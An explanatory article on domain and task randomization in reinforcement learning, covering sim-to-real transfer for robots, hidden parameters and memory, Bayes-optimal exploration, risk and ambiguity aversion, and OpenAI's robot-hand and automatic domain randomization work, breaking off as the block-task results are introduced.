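# Domain and task randomization in reinforcement learning: what it teaches agents about hedging, adapting and experimenting

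## What is randomized in training, and why?

Domain randomization trains robots and other artificial agents in thousands or millions of simulated worlds instead of one, randomly setting the friction, masses, delays, colours or lighting of each. Task randomization applies the same idea to what the agent has to do, randomly setting the goal, the rules or the layout of the world. Engineers took up domain randomization because controllers trained in simulation kept failing on real machines. The resulting agents have since become interesting in their own right, because some appear to adjust to an unfamiliar world within seconds, while others behave more cautiously than their situation calls for.

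### Learning by trial and error in a simulator

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and acts. Its *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what it has observed into the next action. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*. Training is divided into *episodes*, and after each one the training program resets the world and clears any memory the policy has built up. The total reward over an episode is the *return*. The learning algorithm runs many episodes and adjusts the network's weights toward behaviour that led to higher returns.

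Reinforcement learning can require so much practice that training on a physical robot is difficult. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to a target on a table. Each policy took about 100 million steps, which a cluster of 100 processor cores simulated in about eight hours. At roughly 0.04 seconds a step, a single physical arm would have needed a month and a half of continuous practice, and its erratic early movements could have damaged it or injured someone nearby.

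### Why simulated skills fail on real machines

Simulators only approximate the physics of real robots, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways they differ. Simulated limbs are usually perfectly rigid, but real ones bend and vibrate. Simulated motors mostly deliver torque instantly and in proportion to the command, whereas real motors lag and have dead zones. Contact is simulated even less accurately. Real surfaces deform, stick and slip, but simulators use a few contact points and a simple friction law to save computing time. Few simulators model the battery at all, though a drop in battery voltage weakens every joint.

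Training makes errors like these more damaging, because reinforcement learning favors any behavior that raises the return, and exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics can raise it a lot. A policy may score very well this way in simulation but learn a skill that is useless on hardware.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference between how well a given policy performs in each. Only the performance gap has to close for the robot to work. One way to close it is to shrink the reality gap through *system identification*, which means measuring the real machine and tuning the simulator to match. Randomization leaves the simulator inaccurate and is meant to make the policy insensitive to the inaccuracy. If a policy can push a puck at any friction within a wide range, nobody needs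 to know the friction of the actual table. Randomization should also discourage some exploitation of simulator errors, since a trick that works at only one exact friction fails in most of the randomized simulations. But it doesn't discourage tricks that exploit an error shared by all the simulations, such as limbs that are always modeled as rigid.

The objective is easy to write down. Let μ stand for the list of values drawn for a world, and P for the distribution they come from. In a notation slightly simpler than that of Peng and colleagues, training looks for the policy

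$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim P}\big[ J(\pi, \mu) \big], \qquad J(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}\big[ r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1} \,\big|\, \pi, \mu \big]$$

Here T is the length of an episode in steps, r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and J(π, μ) is the average return of policy π in one world μ. The expression on the left averages J over worlds drawn from the distribution P and selects the policy with the highest result, so a single policy has to serve for every world.

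The formula does not include the real world, so success on the robot depends on whether reality resembles a world to which P, chosen by the designer, gives weight. The formula is also an average that weights each world by its probability, so the best policy can do badly in rare worlds if that improves its return enough in common ones. Some variants replace the average with the return in the worst few worlds, or add an adversary that pushes the robot. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) argues that the resulting conservatism is useful when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise sacrifices performance needlessly.

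### From random textures to random physics

The best-known early demonstration of domain randomization did not use reinforcement learning. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network on labelled images to report where an object stood on a table. All the training images came from a simulator with low-quality graphics. For each image, the simulator gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, moved the lights and camera, and placed up to ten irrelevant objects on the table. The images did not look real, but the team hoped that with enough variety, the network might treat a real photograph as "just another variation". On webcam pictures of a real table, the detector was accurate to about 1.5 cm, and a robot relying on it grasped the right object amid clutter in 38 of 40 attempts. Variety seemed to be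 the reason this worked, since accuracy dropped sharply when the team used fewer than 1,000 textures.

Peng and colleagues randomized physics instead of appearance. Their simulator had 95 random parameters. The mass of each link of the arm ranged from a quarter of its default value to four times that value, and joint damping from a fifth to twenty times. They also randomized the puck's mass and friction, the height of the table, the delay between actions and the noise in the sensors. The reward was 0 when the puck lay within a set distance of the target and −1 otherwise. Their main policy was recurrent, which means it kept an internal memory from step to step. They calibrated the simulator very little and did no training on the physical arm.

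On that arm, the recurrent policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A memoryless network trained without randomization succeeded in none of 10. With randomization, the same design succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and in 70% of 20 trials when it also received the last eight states and actions. The increase from zero to 67% is large enough to believe even with so few trials. The further increase from 67% to 89%, which memory would explain, is less certain because the uncertainty on the 67% figure alone is 14 points.

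The team also tried fixing one parameter at a time during training. Fixing the links' masses cut real-world success to 64%, removing the random delay cut it to 29%, and removing the sensor noise cut it to 25%. The delay and noise seem to have mattered most, though a designer working from intuition might well have left them out.

### What varies, what the policy can see, and what it remembers

The pushing robot trained with both random physics and a random goal, since the target also moved between episodes. Friction affects how the robot should push the puck, but the goal determines what is worth doing at all. With random physics and one fixed goal, a policy can succeed by learning a single robust skill. If the goals vary widely, its behaviour has to depend on the goal, and any habit that persists across all of them is more informative. To argue that varied training favours means useful for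 almost any goal, one therefore needs experiments in which the goals differ substantially. The main example is XLand, DeepMind's collection of simulated 3D games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes training there in which the terrain, the goals and the other players varied together.

Which of the drawn values the policy receives matters just as much. The pushing policy received the target's position as an input, but not the 95 physical values. During training, those values did go to a second network, the critic, which estimates the expected return and which the researchers discard after training. In XLand, each player observes its own goal at every step, but not its reward or the other players' goals.

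A *hidden parameter* is a feature of the current world that affects the return but is missing from the policy's inputs. Legged robots illustrate the difference between hidden and visible parameters. In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) trained one policy to control 50 legged robots, from hexapods to humanoids. They randomized limb size, mass and motor strength, among other properties, to produce up to 10 million variants in a training run. The policy received a description of each joint, including its axis and torque limit, which gave it information about the body it was controlling. The researchers then perturbed the same parameters a second time without updating the description, so part of a parameter's value could be hidden from the policy even when the rest was visible.

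A policy that can observe the value of a randomized parameter can learn a different behaviour for each value. If the value is hidden, the policy must either behave in a way that is tolerable whatever the value is or infer the value from what happens. Hedging, caution and experimentation are all responses to hidden values. We can infer little about them from the fact that an agent "trained on millions of variations" unless we also know which variations the agent could observe.

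An agent usually needs memory to work out a randomized parameter's value. A memoryless policy chooses from the current observation alone, so it must treat two worlds that look identical now in the same way, even if the puck slid twice as far in one of them a moment ago. A recurrent policy can remember the slide. Peng and colleagues built theirs for this purpose, hoping the network would learn to do a kind of system identification internally without being told which parameters to identify. Their success rates are consistent with that, but we can't tell from them what the memory contains.

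Memory is also useful only if some randomized property stays fixed long enough for the policy to learn about it. In the pushing task, the masses and friction stayed constant for a whole episode, about four seconds in simulation, so early pushes carried information about later ones. The sensor noise changed at every step, so the policy could only tolerate it. Calling both "randomization" hides the fact that only the masses and friction gave the policy anything to learn while it acted.

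### Randomization in robotics in 2025 and 2026

Aljalbout and colleagues count the method among the most widely used ways of coping with the reality gap and credit it with a part in some of the field's best-known results, including champion-level drone racing. OpenAI automated part of choosing P by widening the ranges as its policy improved, and other groups fit the ranges to real data. But He and Xu, who surveyed 232 works up to November 2026, find that ranges are still chosen largely empirically. They say the method provides robustness "at the risk of conservatism". For a team with a simulator and little real data, they suggest measuring the dynamics that can be measured, randomizing the rest, and letting the policy adapt from its own history, whereas in 2017 part of the method's appeal was that it avoided the measurements.

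The evidence for all this is weaker than one might expect from the number of papers. He and Xu graded 43 claims about transfer from simulation to reality. In 34, the experiment isolated the supposed cause of the result, but only three of those also reported how much the result varied between trials or training runs. They found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims in their full sample, which included other kinds of transfer.

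Randomization still helped in one of the larger recent tests. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 10,000 trials on real robots with vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator gave an average success rate of 33.4% on five real-world tasks, and randomizing the simulator raised it to 42.8%. In separate runs, where the model learned only by imitating demonstrations, varying the camera's position or the table's height generally helped more than varying backgrounds or lighting. In a bell-pressing task, random table heights raised the success rate from 2.7% to 36.9%, and random lighting raised it to 12.3%.

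However, legged robots can learn to walk without having their own dynamics randomized in training. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) hung each robot in the air, swung its legs through a range of frequencies, and fitted a small set of parameters (about 49 for a typical robot) until the simulated legs moved like the real ones. Policies trained this way walked on three main robots and ten others. The researchers still randomized pushes, ground friction and terrain, which makes sense because measurements of a suspended robot can't show what ground it will walk on.

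Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement with randomization on a simulated pendulum, using a second simulator of unknown mass and length to stand in for reality. Returns are negative costs, so closer to zero is better. Training on a wrong initial guess gave −771. Training across the whole plausible range, which contained the true values, gave −749, no real improvement. Estimating the values from ten short measurement runs and training only on those estimates gave −344. Their explanation is that a single policy trained for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum. They limit the claim to cases like theirs, with only two unknowns and a simulator whose equations are exactly right, and they expect randomization to be useful where there is friction, backlash or delay that the simulator cannot represent.

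## What should a policy do when it does not know which world it is in?

A policy trained for many worlds can sometimes do better than Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum policy, which was mediocre in each. Whether it can depends on what it can find out while acting and on how bad a mistake would be. An invented example, small enough to solve by hand, shows how these two factors interact.

### A gripper and an object that may be slippery

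A robot gripper has 10 lifts in an episode, all with the same object. With probability p the object is slippery. The camera image looks the same either way, so the friction is a hidden parameter. The gripper can use each lift in one of these ways:

- A fast lift earns 1 if the object isn't slippery. If it is, the gripper drops it, which costs 20 and ends the episode.
- A slow lift earns 0.6 whatever the friction, and reveals nothing about it.
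- A test tug earns 0 and reveals the friction.

The table lists the return of each sensible plan, and its last row shows the return of a gripper that knows the friction from the start.

| Plan | Not slippery | Slippery | Average at p = 0.5 | Average for any p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | −20 | −5 | 10 − 30p |
| Always slow | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tug first, then choose | 9 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 9 − 3.6p |
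| Friction known | 10 | 6 | 8 | 10 − 4p |

At p = 0.5, a gripper that doesn't know the friction does best by tugging first. Knowing the friction would raise its average return from 6, which it gets by lifting slowly, to 8, a gain of 2. The tug uses up one lift, which would earn a gripper that knows the friction 0.8 on average, so the net gain from tugging first is 1.2.

Tugging is only worthwhile for p between about 0.04 and 0.83. Below that range slippery objects are so rare that the certain loss of a lift outweighs the occasional drop. Above it the tug would nearly always confirm that slow lifting is right. The length of the episode matters as well. With n lifts and p = 0.5, tugging first earns 0.8(n − 1) and always lifting slowly earns 0.6n, so the tug pays only in episodes longer than 4 lifts. (Acquiring a tool or a resource before the goal is known has a similar structure: a cost now,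 for a benefit that needs time to arrive.)

A policy without memory can still tug, but it has lost the result by the next lift, so the tug is a wasted lift. Its only useful choices are to lift fast or slowly, and lifting slowly scores higher on average once p exceeds about 0.13. At p = 0.2, four objects in five would survive fast lifting, yet the best memoryless policy lifts all of them slowly, because always lifting fast would average only 4 points. This policy is *hedging*, which means it does acceptably whichever kind of object it has, but it gives up 4 points whenever the object is not slippery. It is also a *compromise policy*, one that hedges by behaving the same way whatever the hidden parameters are.

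The tug is an experiment in the strict sense because its only benefit is the information it provides. The gripper needs a separate test only because dropping the object is so bad. If a drop carried no penalty and the gripper could pick the object up and carry on, the best plan at p = 0.5 would be to try a fast lift and slow down if it failed. That plan averages 7.7, compared with 7.2 for the tug, because the fast lift earns reward when it works. If a drop carries no penalty but still ends the episode, trying a fast lift averages only 5 and the tug is best again.

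### What memory changes

A much simpler system than a gripper can already defeat every memoryless controller of a standard kind. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, consider a number x that a controller should keep near zero. At each step the world multiplies x by a, which is 1.1 in some worlds and −1.1 in others, and the controller adds a correction u:

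$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t, \qquad a \in \{-1.1,\ 1.1\}$$

Without control, x grows in magnitude by 10% a step in either world. A memoryless linear controller sets u to a fixed multiple k of the current x, so each step multiplies x by a + k. To shrink x, k must lie between −2.1 and −0.1 if a is 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 if a is −1.1, so no single k works in both worlds. But a controller that stores the previous x can set u to −0.21 times that value, which works in both. The previous x has the same sign as the current one in the first world and the opposite sign in the second, so the same rule pushes the next x toward zero in each.

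This controller gets information about its world without running a test, because x moves whether or not the controller acts. Fujinami and colleagues give a second example in which the direction of the controls is unknown, so pushing "up" moves x up in one world and down in the other. No linear controller can stabilize both worlds, even with memory. A nonlinear policy could in principle push, see which way x moves and choose its later pushes accordingly. Control theorists have studied such problems since 1960 under the name *dual control*, because each action both steers the system and reveals how it responds.

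How much does a policy lose by starting out ignorant? Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved bounds on this. They assume that the real world is one of M simulated worlds, all equally likely in training, and that training finds the policy with the highest average return among all those that can use the whole history. They then compare this policy's return in the real world with the return of the best policy for that world. Without memory, the gap can grow in proportion to the episode's length H. With memory it is at most of the order of

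$$D\sqrt{M^3\, H \log(MH)}$$

where D bounds the average number of steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other. The loss *per step* therefore shrinks as episodes get longer, roughly as one over the square root of H. If any two of the worlds respond differently enough to at least one action, the total loss grows more slowly still, with powers of the logarithm of H.

The gripper follows the same pattern. If the object isn't slippery, always lifting slowly loses 0.4 on every lift, while tugging first loses one lift and nothing afterwards.

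To prove the theorem, Chen and colleagues construct a separate policy that uses its observations to find good behaviour for the world it is in. In the easier case, it takes informative actions, rules out worlds that don't fit the results, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. Suppose this policy loses at most C in any world. The trained policy has at least as high an average return, so its average loss is also at most C. Since a loss can't be negative, its loss in any single world is at most M times C. The theorem limits how badly the trained policy can do, but they don't analyse how that policy behaves in the proof, so we can't conclude that it runs a recognizable experiment.

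It also assumes that D is finite, which means the agent can recover from any mistake. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the gap can again grow in proportion to H. For example, if the gripper could not tug, the only action that reveals the friction could also end the episode.

Randomization favours a compromise policy when the agent has no memory. An agent with memory is instead encouraged to find out which world it is in, if there is a safe enough way to do so and enough time left to use the answer. The amount of memory can matter too. In Fujinami and colleagues' simulations of pendulums with random mass and length, performance began to improve substantially only once the controller could use the current state and the four before it.

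### The Bayes-optimal policy

The best plan for the gripper depended on p, on the episode's length and on what the policy had observed so far. The general name for a policy that takes all of this into account correctly is *Bayes-optimal*: it has the highest expected return given the distribution of tasks and everything observed so far. As before, let μ stand for the hidden parameters and P for the distribution they come from in training. Let hₜ be the history up to step t, meaning all observations, actions and rewards. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible world in light of that history:

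$$P(\mu \mid h_t) \;\propto\; P(\mu)\, \times\, P(\text{what the agent observed} \mid \text{what it did},\ \mu)$$

A Bayes-optimal policy weights the worlds in this way and picks the action with the highest expected total return. That total includes returns that become possible only because the action changes the probabilities, so a tug that earns nothing can be the best first move. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing agent on a track that may be slippery. The agent first tests how the car drives and brakes, and accepts a worse result on that attempt.

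Calculating such a policy exactly means finding the best action for every combination of physical state and belief about the world. *VariBASed* (2026) describes this as intractable for most interesting problems. *Meta-reinforcement learning* can approximate the answer by training a policy on many tasks, so that it learns how to learn a new task from experience.

Part of the reason is that domain randomization already has the right objective. It looks for the policy with the highest return averaged over P, and if the policy can use the whole history, the best solution is Bayes-optimal by definition. That leaves the question of how a network could learn to weight the worlds correctly when it never sees μ and nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, point out that the training data are already weighted correctly.

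Suppose the gripper's tug gives the right answer only 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 training episodes that begin with a tug at p = 0.5, about 500 involve slippery objects. The tug indicates "slippery" in about 400 of these and, wrongly, in about 100 of the others. The history is identical in all 500 episodes with a "slippery" result, so the policy has to respond to them in the same way. The object really is slippery in 400 of them, which is the 80% that Bayes' rule would give. When the learning algorithm adjusts the network towards whatever earned the most reward after that history, it therefore averages over the possible worlds in the correct proportions.

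The gripper shouldn't tug when the tug is this unreliable, because the best plan that starts with one averages about 5.6, less than the 6 from lifting slowly throughout. A Bayes-optimal policy experiments only when it expects the information to gain more reward than the experiment loses, so the absence of experiments isn't evidence that training went wrong.

### Do trained networks get there?

Ortega and colleagues' argument applies to training that succeeds completely. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training comes close. They trained 10 recurrent networks on each of 14 tasks simple enough for an exact Bayes-optimal solution. In 10 of the tasks, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent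 repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance using the machine that looks better against learning about the other. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the program drew new hidden values for every episode.

The trained networks behaved almost identically to the exact solutions. Different training runs started with different behaviour but converged. For the bandits, the comparison measured the difference in reward collected, because several policies can be equally good. A match there means that the network earned almost as much reward as the exact solution, though it may have made different choices.

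The study also compared the network's internal computation with that of the Bayes-optimal solution. In the coin task, the Bayes-optimal solution needs to store only the number of heads and tails seen so far. One can treat it as a machine whose state is that pair of counts, and the network as a machine whose state is the activity of its memory units. One machine *simulates* another if the second machine's states can be translated into the first's in a way that preserves both how the states change with each input and the resulting outputs. Mikulik and colleagues trained separate small networks to find the best translation in each direction and measured the remaining errors.

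The Bayes-optimal machine simulated the trained networks very well. The networks didn't always simulate the machine as well, and outputs computed from the translated states were sometimes noticeably off. This is probably because the networks store more information than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they put the Bayes-optimal machine in the same state, but a network may store them differently, and training doesn't reward it for merging the two.

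In one control on the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well into Bayes-optimal ones. A large random network tends to give every input history its own state, and a flexible enough translator can recover almost anything from those states. So decoding a belief from a network's memory doesn't show that the network uses it. The stronger evidence is that, after training, the networks' behaviour, state changes and outputs all matched those of the Bayes-optimal agent.

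These tasks were short and had no equivalent of the tug. In the bandits, every choice gave both reward and information. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the simulation test on tasks that did have an equivalent. In the "Tiger" task, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen for an unreliable hint, with a penalty of 1 each time. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is at least 91% sure, so it usually has to listen several times. In the "oracle bandit", one of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the rest give 1. An eleventh arm never gives more than 1, but the exact amount identifies the good arm.

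Standard meta-reinforcement learning came close to the Bayes-optimal return on the easier versions of Tiger, but fell short on the hardest one, where the hints were least reliable and the tiger also moved around. It also fell short on the oracle bandit, where the network learned to pull the oracle arm first but didn't consistently use the information it gained. A second design, in which part of the network learned to predict the next observation and reward, reached the optimum on both tasks.

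The gripper example suggests one reason why tests are hard to learn. A policy that always lifts slowly earns 6. If it starts tugging before it has learned to act on the result, its return falls to 5.4, so trial and error initially steers it away from tugging. But it can't learn to use the result without tugging. This may be why a trained agent fails to experiment even when experimenting would earn a higher return under its training objective.

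### Caution without risk aversion

The memoryless gripper policy lifts every object slowly, even though only one in five is slippery, because one drop wipes out the gains from dozens of successful fast lifts. Lifting slowly gives it the highest average return a memoryless policy can get, so despite its caution it is not risk-averse in the sense economists and decision theorists use. A *risk-averse* agent dislikes variability in itself and will accept a lower average return to reduce it.

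*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) explains why every Bayes-optimal policy is risk-neutral. Such a policy ranks actions only by expected return, so it treats two actions with the same expected return as equally good, however much their outcomes vary. The paper illustrates this with two boxes of ten marbles each. In the first box, every marble is worth 0. In the second, five marbles are worth 1 and five are worth −1. A Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent between the boxes, while a risk-averse agent chooses the first.

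A choice involves *risk* when the probabilities are known and *ambiguity* when they aren't. If a box contains some marbles of a colour whose payoff hasn't been revealed, a Bayes-optimal agent assigns probabilities to the possible payoffs and then treats the box like any other gamble. An ambiguity-averse agent avoids the box because the probabilities are missing. The economist Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that pessimistic guesses about the contents can't fully explain this behaviour. Someone who avoids an unknown box because they think it probably holds mostly losing marbles should choose it when the winning and losing colours are swapped. In Ellsberg's thought experiments, people avoid the unknown box both times.

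In the gripper example with p = 0.5, tugging first returns either 9 or 5.4, with an average of 7.2 and a variance of 3.24. Always lifting slowly returns exactly 6. An agent that values a plan at its average minus its variance scores the tug at 3.96, so it lifts slowly. An agent that considers only the worst case also lifts slowly, because 5.4 is less than 6. Suppose instead that p could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9 and nobody knows how likely each value is. An ambiguity-averse agent that judges each plan by its least favourable p scores the tug at 5.76 and again lifts slowly. All of these attitudes therefore make the agent less inquisitive here than a Bayes-optimal one, which tugs first because that earns more on average, even though it earns less than slow lifting when the object is slippery.

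Grau-Moya and colleagues then changed the training to produce such attitudes. For risk, they let the simulator take the agent's own expectations into account. Suppose an action would normally lead to outcome o with probability T(o), and let V(o) be the agent's current estimate of how good that outcome is. The modified simulator uses

$$\rho(o) \;\propto\; T(o)\, e^{\beta V(o)}$$

With a negative β, outcomes that the agent values turn up less often than they should. If β is −1, a fair draw between winning 1 and losing 1 pays out only about 12% of the time. The agent learns values suited to this rigged world, and for small β these values are approximately

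$$\text{average of } V \;+\; \beta \times \text{variance of } V$$

An agent trained with a negative β penalizes variability when it returns to a fair world. The researchers tested the method with two urns, one that always paid 0 and one with a varying mixture of winning, losing and neutral marbles. With β at −1, the agents chose the certain urn most of the time, and they gambled more as β increased. At β = 0, which does not train for risk sensitivity, they were close to risk-neutral but not exactly so, which the researchers suspect comes from imperfections in the learning algorithm.

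To train agents to respond to ambiguity, the researchers needed a signal that a situation was unfamiliar. They separately trained 20 agents on urns with red, white and green marbles. The agents agreed about these colours but disagreed about colours they had never seen, so their disagreement could serve as the signal. A second policy then learned to act on a summary of the 20 agents' value estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which were new to the 20. When blue marbles lost money, the policy learned to avoid urns that the 20 disagreed about, and when they paid, it learned to seek such urns out. It responded the same way to yellow marbles, which were new to both the policy and the 20 agents. Similar agents that collected marbles on a small grid avoided or sought out new grey marbles, depending on their training. The ambiguity-averse ones also collected slightly fewer good marbles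 because they steered around the grey ones.

This aversion may not be a separate preference, because the second policy learned it by maximizing average return like any other, in training where disagreement among the 20 agents did predict losses. One could reasonably describe the policy as Bayes-optimal for a wider distribution in which unfamiliar things tend to be bad. In practice, it differs from an ordinarily trained policy because its caution carries over to things outside the original distribution, where ordinary training provides none.

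Standard training maximizes average return across worlds, so if a robot turns out cautious after randomized training, the first explanation to try is that some of those worlds contained lopsided or irreversible losses. Demonstrating risk aversion would require offering the policy options with equal average returns but different spreads and seeing which it chose.

### Where the theory stops applying

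Ideal training ends in a Bayes-optimal policy, but Mikulik and colleagues note that real training gets there only if the network can represent that policy and the learning algorithm finds it. They also trained networks without recurrent memory that received only a window of recent steps. Short windows hurt performance badly. In some tasks, networks with a window as long as the episode performed almost as well as the recurrent networks, while in others the improvement levelled off before that.

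Even for linear systems, it is hard to guarantee that the learning algorithm finds the best controller. Fujinami and colleagues proved this for their algorithm only by assuming that the randomized systems are close to one another and that the search starts from a controller that already stabilizes all of them. Their condition becomes stricter as the controller's memory gets longer, although longer memory makes it easier to find a controller that works for all the systems.

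A policy trained on a limited number of worlds can need to hedge even when the designer has hidden nothing from it. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to name the item of clothing in a picture, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess and as many guesses as it needed. The picture determines the answer, so the best policy on the training pictures is to give that answer, and a standard algorithm learned to do so. When the agent misread a new picture, it kept repeating the same wrong guess. An agent that moved on to its next most likely answer after each wrong guess performed equally well in training and much better on new pictures.

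The agent did not know how well the network's skill would carry over to new pictures, and training never exposed that uncertainty because the agent could master every training picture. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy for new situations is Bayes-optimal with respect to all the worlds that fit the training data. This policy can differ from the best policy for the training worlds. Training on many worlds reduces the difference, as does their method, which trains several policies together to approximate the missing uncertainty. The method improved results on several procedurally generated video games.

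Finally, the designer sets the policy's prior by choosing what goes into the simulator. If only 2% of the training objects were slippery, the ideal gripper policy is to lift fast without testing, but that policy will average −5 in a warehouse where half the objects are slippery. Chen and colleagues' guarantee for continuous ranges of parameters requires that training give some weight to worlds close to the real one, and Ortega and colleagues likewise assume that the true world is among those the training can generate. If the real world is outside that set, even a policy that tests carefully tests for the wrong things. For example, an object that grips well but shatters under a fast lift would pass the tug test, so the gripper would lift it fast and break it.

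## How was OpenAI's robot hand trained, and did wider randomization help?

If the real world may lie outside the training distribution, one remedy is to widen the distribution. OpenAI tried this with a five-fingered robot hand. In 2018 its researchers chose the randomization ranges themselves, and in 2019 an algorithm widened the ranges as the policy improved. The policies trained with the algorithm did much better on the real hand, but other things had changed besides the ranges.

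### Turning a block with hand-tuned ranges

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with 24 tendon-driven joints. Motion-capture cameras tracked the fingertips, and either those cameras or three ordinary ones tracked the block. About 12 times a second, the policy chose how far to move each joint. Whenever the block reached its target orientation, the hand received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

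At each step, the reward was the reduction in the angle between the block and its target. Reaching a target added 5, and dropping the block subtracted 20. One drop therefore cancelled the bonuses for four targets, so the reward favored careful handling.

At the start of each training episode, the simulator drew new random values for its physical parameters. The block's size varied by up to 5% either way and surface friction by up to 30%, while masses ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times their defaults and joint damping from 0.3 to 3 times. The team centred many of these ranges on measurements of the real hand. They also added effects that the simulator lacked, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions, tracking markers that briefly froze, and small random forces on the block. They didn't use the hand's touch sensors, because they couldn't simulate the readings realistically. The policy was a long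 short-term memory network (LSTM), a common kind of recurrent network.

In ten trials on the real hand, the policy reached 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1 targets, an average of 18.8. In simulation it averaged 43.4. To measure what the randomization contributed, the team trained four more policies with some or all of it removed, and alternated between the policies on the robot so that wear would affect them all equally. With no randomization, the average was 1.1. It was 3.5 when only the random physics was removed, and also 3.5 when only the added effects were removed. Removing only the sensor noise gave an average of 15.1, which is too close to 18.8 to distinguish in ten trials.

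Full randomization lengthened training from about 3 years of simulated experience in an unvaried simulator to about 100 years for the same performance. Memory also seems to have mattered, since a memoryless policy averaged only 4.7 consecutive successful rotations on the robot, though the team ran those trials at a different time and the robot often needed repairs in between. In an unvaried simulator, where no physics was hidden, a memoryless policy learned as fast and as well as the LSTM.

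The randomization ranges also suited the block better than other objects. After further training on an octagonal prism, the policy averaged 7.8 targets. With a sphere, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. The researchers thought this might be because they hadn't randomized anything related to rolling.

### From a block to a Rubik's cube

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, kept the robot hand, the rewards and the LSTM design but enlarged the network. Kociemba's solver, a conventional program, computed the sequence of moves that would solve the cube, and the network only carried them out, one at a time. Each move was either a *flip*, which brings a different face to the top, or a *rotation*, which turns the top face by 90 degrees.

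That is still much harder than turning a block. The simulated cube had 26 pieces and 66 degrees of freedom. A face that is slightly out of line locks the faces next to it. The team calibrated the cube's physics only roughly and relied on randomization for the rest.

OpenAI trained the cube policy for several months on 64 GPUs and about 29,000 CPU cores, giving it roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. During those months, the team also changed the simulator, the algorithm and the network. When they changed the network's architecture, they trained the new network to imitate the old one instead of starting over. Because the best policies came from a long series of adjustments, it is hard to credit their performance to any single factor.

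### How automatic domain randomization works

Choosing the ranges for the block had taken months of adjusting them and trying the results on the robot. *Automatic domain randomization* (ADR) replaces that work with a loop:

1. Start with a single simulated world, using values calibrated on the real hand. Every range has zero width.
2. Pick one parameter at random and fix it at the upper or lower edge of its current range. Draw all the other parameters from their ranges as usual.
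3. Run the policy in that world and record how many targets it reaches.
4. After 240 results for the same edge, take their average. If it is 20 or more, move the edge outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move the edge inward by 0.02. In between, leave it alone. Then discard the results and start collecting again.

Half of the runs test an edge in this way, the other half draw every parameter from its range, and the policy learns from both.

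The step of 0.02 is in the algorithm's own units, which the simulator converts into physical ones. One outward step at the upper limit of the cube's size range makes the largest possible cube about 0.3% larger. By the end of training, the simulated cubes measured between 4.9 and 6.6 cm, or about 50 net steps in each direction.

Akkaya and colleagues summarize the width of all the ranges in one number, the *ADR entropy*. If there are d parameters, and parameter i is drawn evenly between a lower edge φᵢᴸ and an upper edge φᵢᴴ, the entropy is

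$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

It is the average of the logarithms of the widths, measured in *nats per dimension*, where a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A value of 0 means that a typical range is 1 unit wide, negative values mean narrower ranges, and each increase of about 0.7 doubles the typical width.

ADR widens a range as long as the policy keeps performing well. It uses no data from the robot after the initial calibration, so it can't determine how much variation the policy needs to work on the real robot, and the designer still has to choose which parameters to randomize. To cover effects missing from the simulator, the team added a second, smaller network, with random weights that changed every episode, to disturb the hand's movements and push on the object. In simulated tests, this worked better than an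 adversary trained to make the policy fail. The researchers attributed the result to variety helping more than a strong opponent does.

### Results on the block

The team first tested ADR on the earlier block task, running ten trials per policy on the real hand. The simulation scores below come from environments sampled from the hand-tuned ranges, and the real-robot averages include standard errors.

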